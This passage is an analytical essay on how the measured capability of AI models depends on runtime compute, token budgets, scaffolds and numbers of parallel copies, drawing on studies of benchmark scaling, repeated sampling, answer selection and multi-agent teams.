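Harding and Sharadin's full definition, in the paper with UNIFORM, is that a model can do X if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X.

One proposed test for whether a model is attempting a task is to vary the question. If the model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", we can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, then reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same. A model that is adding should pass both checks, while one that is repeating a number from its instructions will fail at least one.

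They hold fixed the weights, the architecture (the structure of calculations that use the weights) and what counts as success. The prompt, the scaffold and the way software picks tokens are background conditions. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in poor light without having lost the ability. The lighting and the time he is allowed to look at each vase are both background conditions.

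Time is therefore not part of the capability. But the definition requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions, so success with even the largest budget counts. The definition then allows infinite time, as Thurstone's does.

I think the clause about trying helps less than it might. Suppose we put UNIFORM in a loop that keeps sampling until a checker accepts the result. The final output changes when we change the password but not when we reword the request. So the loop passes the test for trying, and given unlimited time it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin could answer that the loop and the checker are trying, rather than UNIFORM, which ignores its input. They do say that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model, and that their behavioural test is not the only possible one.

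This answer works for UNIFORM because UNIFORM contributes nothing. It is less clear whether it works for a real model that finds our 200-token proof once in a thousand attempts. That model is 10⁹⁹⁷ times as likely as UNIFORM to succeed on each attempt, so it deserves much of the credit when a loop finds the proof by retrying it 3,000 times. Above some number of retries, the credit presumably belongs to the loop instead, but the definition does not give that number, and I don't see how it could without a budget.

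Harding and Sharadin also define deployment-specific abilities, for which the evaluator fixes whatever conditions the developer fixes in real use. A token limit would be one of these conditions, so the claim "this model can do X in this product" includes a budget.

### Capability as a curve

One could report results for many budgets instead of choosing one. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a theoretical basis for this, although its subject is wider than budgets. It argues that capabilities are dispositions, properties that consist in what a thing would do under various conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Measuring its fragility means finding out how its chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow.

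In the same way, they would measure a system's skill at arithmetic by varying the number of steps and digits and recording how the chance of a correct answer changes. The result is a function,

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*),

where *v* is the behaviour, *π* stands for the conditions and *θ* for the properties of the system. They insist that evaluators define the conditions in advance and independently of the system's results. Otherwise "difficult" just means "whatever the system got wrong".

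A single benchmark score leaves out all of this. They compare reporting one to dipping eight things, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea, counting five reactions, and announcing that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%.

They list the time available for deliberation among the conditions that may matter. In one of their physical examples, whether sugar dissolves depends on the temperature of the water, the surface area of the sugar and how long it stays in. A chemist can measure how much dissolves after each length of time without deciding whether the time is part of the sugar or something it is given, and the resulting curve describes the sugar. On this view, a model's capability would be its whole curve of success against budget.

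The curve also distinguishes UNIFORM from the best model, even though the two are equal with unlimited time. UNIFORM's success rate is practically zero at every feasible budget and rises only at budgets that are physically impossible.

This seems to me the best of the definitions, but in practice evaluators have to stop somewhere, and beyond that point the curve is a guess. Voudouris and colleagues want theories good enough to extrapolate from, like those engineers use to estimate a material's strength without breaking it, but they admit that AI has none yet.

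Jo and Wilson ask only that evaluators state what they mean by capability. Most evaluators report an average score, and so assume that every question is equally informative and that errors are random noise. Item response theory, a method from psychology, instead estimates an underlying ability and gives more weight to more informative questions. Jo and Wilson applied several such methods to seven open models on eight tasks. They found that one model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a higher estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were harder.

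A small budget usually pushes results in one direction, so averaging over many questions won't remove its effect the way it cancels out random errors. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record, among other things, which factors they held fixed. For their own study, they report constant settings, no reasoning, and no picking of the best of several answers. This is roughly an explicit budget, although a token limit would make it more precise.

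### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose model A solves 40% of a set of tasks with a budget of $1 per task and 45% with $1,000. Model B solves 20% and 80% at the same budgets. If each model's score rises by a constant number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in budget, A gains about 1.7 points each time and B gains 20. Both models then solve roughly 42% of the tasks at a budget of about $12 per task.

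| Way of judging | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 40% | 20% | A |
| Score at $1,000 | 45% | 80% | B |
| Cost of solving 30% | less than $1 | about $3 | A |
| Cost of solving 60% | more than $1,000 | $100 | B |
| Most points per dollar, from $1 up | 40 | 20 | A |
| Average from $1 to $1,000, each tenfold step counting equally | 42.5% | 50% | B |

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing each model in its own best conditions, which favours B, unless the comparison is about a deployment with a $1 limit. Thurstone's definition also favours B, at least as far as anyone has tested. The average in the last row depends on the range chosen, and A would win easily if the range ran from one cent to $10.

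A company with 1,000 tasks and $1,000 gets about 400 of them done with A and 200 with B. With the same money and a single task, its chance of getting the task done is 45% with A and 80% with B. If it can check answers cheaply, it can try A on every task for $1 each and then spend $1,000 on B for each of the 60% that A fails. This costs an average of $601 per task and solves at least as many tasks as B alone.

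So I think neither model is more capable without qualification, just as neither a sprinter nor a marathon runner is simply the faster runner. But if one model's curve is above another's at every budget anyone might use, we can call it more capable without stating a budget. This is usually the case when we compare a recent large model with a small one from five years earlier. We need to state the budget when the curves cross, or when we judge a single model against a fixed standard, as in "it can write working malware".

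The unit of the budget also matters. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, $1 buys what used to cost $10, and the models score about 42% and 40%. After another tenfold fall in price, they score 43% and 60%, so the ranking at $1 has reversed even though neither model's weights have changed.

A budget in tokens doesn't have this problem, and the choice of unit also affects how speed and copies count. Faster hardware helps only when the limit is on clock time. The same is true of extra copies, because under a limit on total tokens they just divide up the same supply. Someone who says that speed is part of capability may therefore just be assuming a deadline, while someone who disagrees is assuming a token limit.

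### Whose capability is it?

"Model A" could mean the weights, one running instance, or the whole system. Voudouris and colleagues say that none of these is correct for every purpose, but that evaluators must choose one and state their choice. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, though the glass and the box together may survive a fall. Similarly, a model may be able to produce something harmful even if the product that contains it cannot, because of its filters.

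Harding and Sharadin define the model as its weights and architecture, partly for a practical reason. They think a feature belongs to the model if evaluators hold it fixed in all their tests of that model, and is otherwise a background condition. Evaluators vary prompts and scaffolds, so these are conditions. A token budget is also a condition as long as evaluators vary it. If they all used the same budget, it would count as part of the model under this rule, which is odd, though it may fairly describe how people talk about benchmark scores.

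They leave hardware out because people don't normally say what GPT-4 can do on particular chips, though they accept that one could attribute capabilities to a model together with its hardware. Speed would then be a property of the combined system that has the capability.

The weights alone can't produce a score at any budget. We can attribute to them the whole curve of how well they would do at each budget with a stated scaffold. A system that comes with a token limit operates at one point on that curve. If the operator raises the limit, the system can do more but the curve doesn't change, so the two people who disagreed about the four configurations could both be right about runtime compute.

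What an instance can do also depends on its context in that particular run. An instance that has used up most of its context has less room to work in than a fresh one, and an instance whose context happens to contain the password can open the file at once.

The number of copies is harder to account for than the budget. When 10,000 instances check 10,000 separate contracts, the result follows from what one instance can do. When they divide up a single project, the result also depends on who assigns the parts and how the instances share what they find. These arrangements are part of the scaffold, and Harding and Sharadin would treat a complex enough scaffold as a new model. The capability would then belong to the organised group, and one could not infer it from the curve for a single instance.

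## How much more can the same model do with more runtime compute?

The gain from more runtime compute varies widely by task. McFadyen and colleagues measured how often twelve recent models succeeded at different token budgets. On some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the models kept solving more tasks as budgets grew well beyond what evaluators normally allow. On one benchmark, hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference.

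### How the study worked

The main experiment compared six models that came out between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six had the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. They worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 jobs that a model does by typing commands into a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects.
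- FrontierMath: 12 very hard maths problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many subjects. The team left out the multiple-choice questions, which a model with many tries could answer by elimination.
- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, which another model marks against doctors' checklists.

The team also reused results from two hacking tests. Ten models had taken the first, a set of 71 "capture the flag" exercises in which a model has to exploit weaknesses in software to find a hidden piece of text. Five models had taken the second, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

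Each run in the main experiment had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the hacking tests had limits of 50 and 100 million. After submitting an answer, the model could revise it or try something different, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right (or, for HealthBench, how well it had scored) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A separate language model ended a run when three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Each model had five runs with this feedback and five without it on every task.

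A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To work out what the extra tokens added, the team needed to know how many tokens evaluators usually allow, but 42 of the 61 published sources it checked gave no token limit. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or turns instead, so the team counted how many tokens its own runs had used before those limits would have stopped them.

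| Benchmark | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Increase | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1 |
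| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase, so that the five gains can be compared. The paper describes its budgets as ten to a thousand times the usual ones, but for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro this is true only relative to the lowest published budgets. Relative to the highest, the increases are small. TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is not negligible, given that it came from less than 40% more tokens.

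Scores rose by 0.3 points on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but over very different increases in budget. The HealthBench budget grew 625-fold, while the SWE-Bench Pro budget less than doubled, so the SWE-Bench Pro gain can't be used to predict the effect of a budget of 300 million tokens.

Some models also gained far more than others. The average gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam was 12 points, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around it.

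### Is the curve still rising?

A model's average gain over a wide range doesn't tell us whether its score was still going up at the end. For this, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the largest budget *B*, the growth rate there is

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 66% with 10 million, it has gained 6 points from one doubling. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the curve's slope at 10 million tokens is about 6 × 3.3, or 20 points per tenfold increase. This doesn't mean the model would solve 86% of tasks with 100 million tokens, because the slope can change as tokens increase, and the model can't solve more than 100% of tasks.

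The team calls growth weak if *g* is below 1, meaning that the last doubling adds less than 0.3 points. That threshold is very small for so few runs. On FrontierMath, each model had 60 runs with feedback and 60 without, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and raises *g* to 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs of each kind, two late successes are enough to raise *g* above 1.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Opus 4 and GPT-5) levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Results on Humanity's Last Exam were mixed. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

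### What newer models do with the same tokens

A newer model might beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solved, by using fewer tokens per solution, or by succeeding in more of its runs. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately, as reach, efficiency and reliability. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, which rules out a single lucky success. They measured efficiency and reliability only on tasks within reach.

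Reach grew with each generation of models on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag exercises. The increase was largest on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag exercises, where it came mostly from the harder tasks. Reliability improved everywhere except on HealthBench.

The trend in efficiency was less consistent. Newer models used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this makes them look less efficient than they are. But the overall pattern was the same when the comparison included only tasks that every model had solved.

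FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are also the two benchmarks with the largest gains from bigger budgets. Newer models did better on them mainly by making progress in long runs that would not have helped an older model. A test with a small budget would miss much of this improvement.

All six models had the same token budget and scaffold, so the differences between their curves must come from the models themselves rather than their budgets. An operator can buy more tokens for Opus 4, but on FrontierMath the extra tokens soon stop helping.

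### Tokens, tries and being told the answer

The study's extra budget also gives the model extra chances to submit an answer, which is a separate advantage. Between a run's first submission and its best one, the success rate rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all of the gain came within the first three or four submissions on most of these benchmarks, but took 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

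Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was clear but much smaller (16 points with feedback and 13 without). On the other three benchmarks, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of the 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback rather than computation, because the model was told when its answer was wrong and could try again. The gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, and the lower figure is the better estimate of what extra tokens do on their own. In real use, a programmer's tests can often supply this kind of feedback, but someone asking an expert question usually doesn't know the answer and so can't tell the model whether it is right.

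Even the 8.3 points may be too high, because any correct submission counts. When the team scored only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The curves had much the same shape under all three rules.

### One long run or ten short ones

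An operator with 10 million tokens could use them on one run or on ten runs of a million each. The team compared the two options at the same total token budget using pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 tokens |
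| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

(For this comparison, the team counted a HealthBench answer as correct if it scored above the median.)

Splitting the budget into separate attempts helps a lot with questions that a model can answer in a single short attempt, where a fresh start may lead to a better idea. It helps much less with software and FrontierMath problems, because a model needs many tokens to make progress on them and a tenth of the budget may run out first. The FrontierMath gain of 0.028 is a third of one problem out of twelve.

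There are two reasons to be careful with the larger gains. Pass@10 gives credit if any of the ten answers is right, so someone still has to recognise the right one. Also, the single run and the ten fresh starts had the same budget but may not have used the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 2% used up their 5 million tokens. A single run that ends early leaves most of its budget unused, whereas ten fresh starts probably use more of it.

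Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. With only six models, the trend is rough, but it fits the results on reach. A model that can sustain a long piece of work loses more when an operator splits it up.

### Can more thinking make the answer worse?

The curves in this study cannot go down, because a run counts as correct once it has produced a correct answer, whatever the model does afterwards. If extra thinking led a model to abandon a right answer, the curve would stay flat.

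*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by scoring only a model's final answer at each budget. It tested two open models with 32 billion weights each, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model stopped reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the model reached the limit, the software made it answer.

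On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. On 198 science questions, accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. Accuracy on easy problems peaked with far fewer tokens than on hard ones. In one example, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then changed its answer to 198 to correct for possible double counting.

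The falls are small, at less than one problem in 60 on the AIME and about five in 198 on the science questions. The paper's counts of changed answers don't help much either, because they cannot be right as described. It reports 31 changes from right to wrong from 1,000 tokens upwards, but 79 from 12,000 tokens upwards, which is part of that range. Its reading of 80 individual cases is more useful. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

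Forcing a model to keep reasoning might itself lower its accuracy, so the team also looked at long chains of reasoning that the DeepSeek model had written without being forced to. Accuracy was lower for the longest of these too. But a model that isn't forced to continue will presumably reason longest about the problems that are hardest for it, and it would get more of those wrong anyway.

The HealthBench result from McFadyen and colleagues suggests that stronger models also abandon good answers, but the software also pushed those models to continue. After each submission, a prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try something quite different. Runs without feedback continued until the model repeated itself or ran out of tokens. In both studies, the first large increases in budget improved performance on mathematics far more than any later increase reduced it, so neither study suggests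 that long reasoning is harmful in general.

Extra attempts can also make results worse when software has to choose between them. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, explain that a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers will pass more of them as the number of attempts grows. If a model scores the candidates and picks the highest, adding candidates gives more chances that a wrong one will score highest. They therefore define a scaling curve as how performance varies with the budget, without assuming that it rises.

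### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

All the tasks so far have known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose ones that he considered both important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

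OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

With the limit at $300, Astra solved two problems, and at around $550 it would have solved three. Some runs went over the limit by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators charged its runs at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. The runs that failed had actually spent between $545 and $572. One run disproved a third conjecture for $405, but the evaluators removed it from the score because it was over the limit.

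That third problem dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, the largest number can be smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ for some large values of *n*.

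The evaluators then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different scaffold. Across all of them, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the one from 1931) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the five as a benchmark score, because the budgets, scaffolds and number of attempts all varied. So we can't use these results to plot a proper curve of performance against runtime compute, and some of the extra solutions may be due more to a second or third try than to a longer one.

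The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 altogether, or 2% of the total. The rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Astra usually solved a problem for a few hundred dollars if it could solve it at all, and a few more attempts at the other problems made no difference. But an operator can't tell beforehand which problems Astra can solve, and so has to pay for the failures as well.

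The budget also has to cover both finding a proof and writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, the proof in ordinary language took 18 pages, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Astra may have found arguments that it didn't have enough budget to write out in full.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, including 12 beyond the five Astra solved. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. A failed $300 attempt is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond the reach of AI, though this doesn't show that Astra would have solved the other 12 with a bigger budget.

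### A higher score from less compute

Astra was also tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The 37-point gap is larger than the previous record score of 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

It would be easy to take this for another gain from runtime compute, but the higher score was the cheaper one. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks:

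| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two scaffolds differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning, and condenses the history when it gets too long. In games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

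OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold then discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the context grew too long. Changing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens the model wrote to a sixth. OpenAI sells the service that includes these settings, so it had a reason to publicise the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support the result.

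The table also shows that, with both scaffolds, maximum effort cost less in total than no reasoning, presumably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. A setting that increases computation per step can reduce it per task, so it matters whether an evaluator reports computation per step or per task.

The weights clearly matter as well as the scaffold, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, although OpenAI measured that on a different set of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the 99.9% to the scaffold, but the 62.7% also came from a scaffold, and no model can play the games without one.

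### What a flat curve shows

On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, two of the five models levelled off before they had used 100 million tokens, but for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have got stuck early in the attack. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

Another reason the HealthBench curves are flat is that almost every run stopped early because the model had started repeating itself. No run without feedback used its full 10 million tokens, and only 0.5% of runs with feedback did. Although the curve extends to 10 million tokens, it mainly shows that these models, with this scaffold, soon run out of new answers. On TerminalBench, where the curves were still rising, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget.

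The HealthBench models that gained 0.3 points from a longer run gained 28 points from ten separate runs, when scored on the best of the ten answers. They could already produce better answers, but extending a single run didn't get them to do so. The small gain from the longer run could also be due to the marking or to what the models know about medicine, and McFadyen and colleagues say they can't separate these possibilities with a single scaffold. They describe all their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve.

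FrontierMath results need extra caution because its twelve problems are public and may have been in the training data of some newer models. A flat curve on this benchmark might mean only that the unsolved problems are unusually hard.

A rising curve is easier to interpret than a flat one. It proves that the score at the smaller budget understated what the model could do, since the same weights did better with more. A flat curve supports a narrower conclusion, that someone who keeps the scaffold and raises only the token limit will gain little, up to the largest budget tested. This is useful to know for HealthBench, because most users will do no more than raise the limit. But an evaluator who had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the Standard scaffold could have raised the reasoning effort to its maximum, seen the score approach 63%, and had no way of knowing that the same model could reach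 99.9% for less money.

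## What can many copies do that one cannot?

When a longer run stops helping, an operator can still start more copies. The copies can all attempt the same problem, split a job between them, or work as a team and message each other.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This gives the formula we used earlier for the chance of at least one success:

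1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a hundred copies have a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred have a 95% chance. The copies never communicate, and none is better at the problem than a single copy would be. One copy that started afresh a hundred times would also have a 63% chance but would take a hundred times as long, so using copies this way only saves time.

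In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, up to 250 attempts to fix each of a set of faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each.

This is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula seems to imply. If every attempt at every fault had a 15.9% chance of success, 27 copies would have fixed 99% of the faults.

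### Blind spots that all the copies share

The 15.9% is an average over faults the model fixes almost every time and faults it almost never fixes. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to be bad at the same things.

If a model has no chance on 40% of its tasks and a one-in-sixty chance on each of the others, its average success rate is 1%. Putting that average into the formula predicts that a hundred copies will solve 63% of the tasks, but they solve 49%. A thousand copies solve 60%, and a million still solve 60%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that whenever tasks differ in difficulty, using the average success rate in the formula gives too high an answer, and that the share of tasks solved can never exceed the share on which *p* is above zero.

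Brown and colleagues found that eight small models called Pythia solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspect the models had seen too little code in training.

Most hard tasks probably have a success rate that is tiny but not zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such tasks slow average progress across many tasks. On any single task, the chance that every copy fails shrinks exponentially as copies are added. But the copies soon solve the easy tasks, and further progress has to come from tasks on which each copy is less and less likely to succeed. The share of tasks left unsolved might then, for example, only halve with each tenfold increase in copies.

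A tiny success rate is easy to mistake for zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski et al., 2026) collected 1,000 maths problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed 128 times in a row. Another 128 attempts at each solved 19% of them. Dividing the same number of attempts between up to ten hints per problem, written by a smaller model, solved 39.2%.

The smaller model had extra training in writing useful hints, so some of the improvement came from new weights. But in an earlier test, the larger model wrote its own hints without any extra training. On 178 problems that it had failed 100 times, 50 new attempts solved 11.8% without hints and 18.4% with them. Some apparent blind spots therefore seem to arise because copies start in much the same way, and an operator can partly fix this by giving them different starting points.

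### Picking the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if any copy gets it right, but a hundred copies can produce a hundred different answers, and someone has to recognise the right one.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving Llama-3-8B, another open model, a set of competition maths problems. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. They then tried to choose an answer without using the answer key, by taking the most common one or having another model score them. Over the same range of attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

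Adding copies eventually stops improving a vote's accuracy because voting finds the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand copies is then almost always wrong, which is worse than using a single copy. If the right answer is the most common one, even at only 40%, a large vote is almost always right. Bay and Yearick show that the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

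A reliable program for checking answers avoids this problem, but the tests that Brown and colleagues used were not always reliable. For 11.3% of the software faults, the tests could pass a repair on one run and fail it on another. For 35 of the 122 programming competition problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

### Splitting a job

Copies can also do different parts of a job at the same time. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain is limited by whatever cannot be divided. If *n* copies can divide a share *f* of the work perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

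1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*].

If 90% of a job can be divided among copies, 100 copies finish it about 9.2 times as fast as one. A job that takes one copy ten hours would include one hour of work that must be done in order, and 100 copies could do the other nine hours of work in 5.4 minutes. Another 9,900 copies would save only about five more minutes. A single copy running at ten times the speed would finish the whole job in an hour, which no number of ordinary copies could quite match.

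Amdahl's law also overestimates the speedup, because it leaves out the work of handing out the parts and combining the results. Suppose each copy adds 36 seconds of this work, which has to be done one copy at a time. The ten-hour job is then fastest with 30 copies, at 96 minutes. Each additional copy makes it slower, and with 100 copies it takes 125 minutes.

But the law assumes that the job stays the same size. Almost all the work of checking contracts can be divided among copies, and a company with more copies can check more contracts.

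### How much research can a hundred copies do?

Nobody knows what share of research is divisible, and economists who study growth usually describe the problem differently. Following work by Charles Jones in the 1990s, they count *N* researchers as

*N*^λ

units of effective labour, where the exponent λ is normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. If it is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers count as ten times the labour, and if it is 0.75, they count as about 32 times. Jones called the loss "stepping on toes", because researchers duplicate each other's work.

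With λ at 0.5, 100 copies count as 10, which is close to the 9.2 from Amdahl's law. But 10,000 copies count as 100, while Amdahl's law still gives slightly less than 10. An experiment with 100 copies could therefore fit both formulas, and we would learn very little from it about 10,000 copies.

Suppose 100 copies each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random to investigate. By the repeated-attempts formula, they cover about 63 of the ideas, which corresponds to an exponent λ of 0.9. If the copies have the same tastes and all choose from the same ten ideas, they cover only those ten, and λ is 0.5. If somebody assigns a different idea to each copy, they cover all 100, and λ is 1. The exponent depends on how alike the copies are and how well somebody organises them, so research by copies may not have a single λ.

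Evidence from human research doesn't provide a reliable value for λ either. Comparing the number of researchers with the number of discoveries isn't enough, because discoveries may also be getting harder to make. In one participant's unpublished count, described in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion, advances per scientist fell by about the same factor as the number of scientists rose. Thousands of times as many scientists were making about as many advances as before, so λ would be close to zero if nothing else had changed. But if each advance had become thousands of times harder, λ could be 1.

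A value estimated from human researchers might not apply to copies anyway. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, whereas the ten-thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. On the other hand, new copies of the same model don't add the different training and interests that new human researchers bring.

### Do teams do better than one agent?

A team can reduce duplication by giving its members different work, but organising them uses some of its computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computation. Some teams had a coordinator that handed out work and checked the results. In others, members debated as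 equals, combined debate with a coordinator, or worked separately while software joined their outputs.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
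| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

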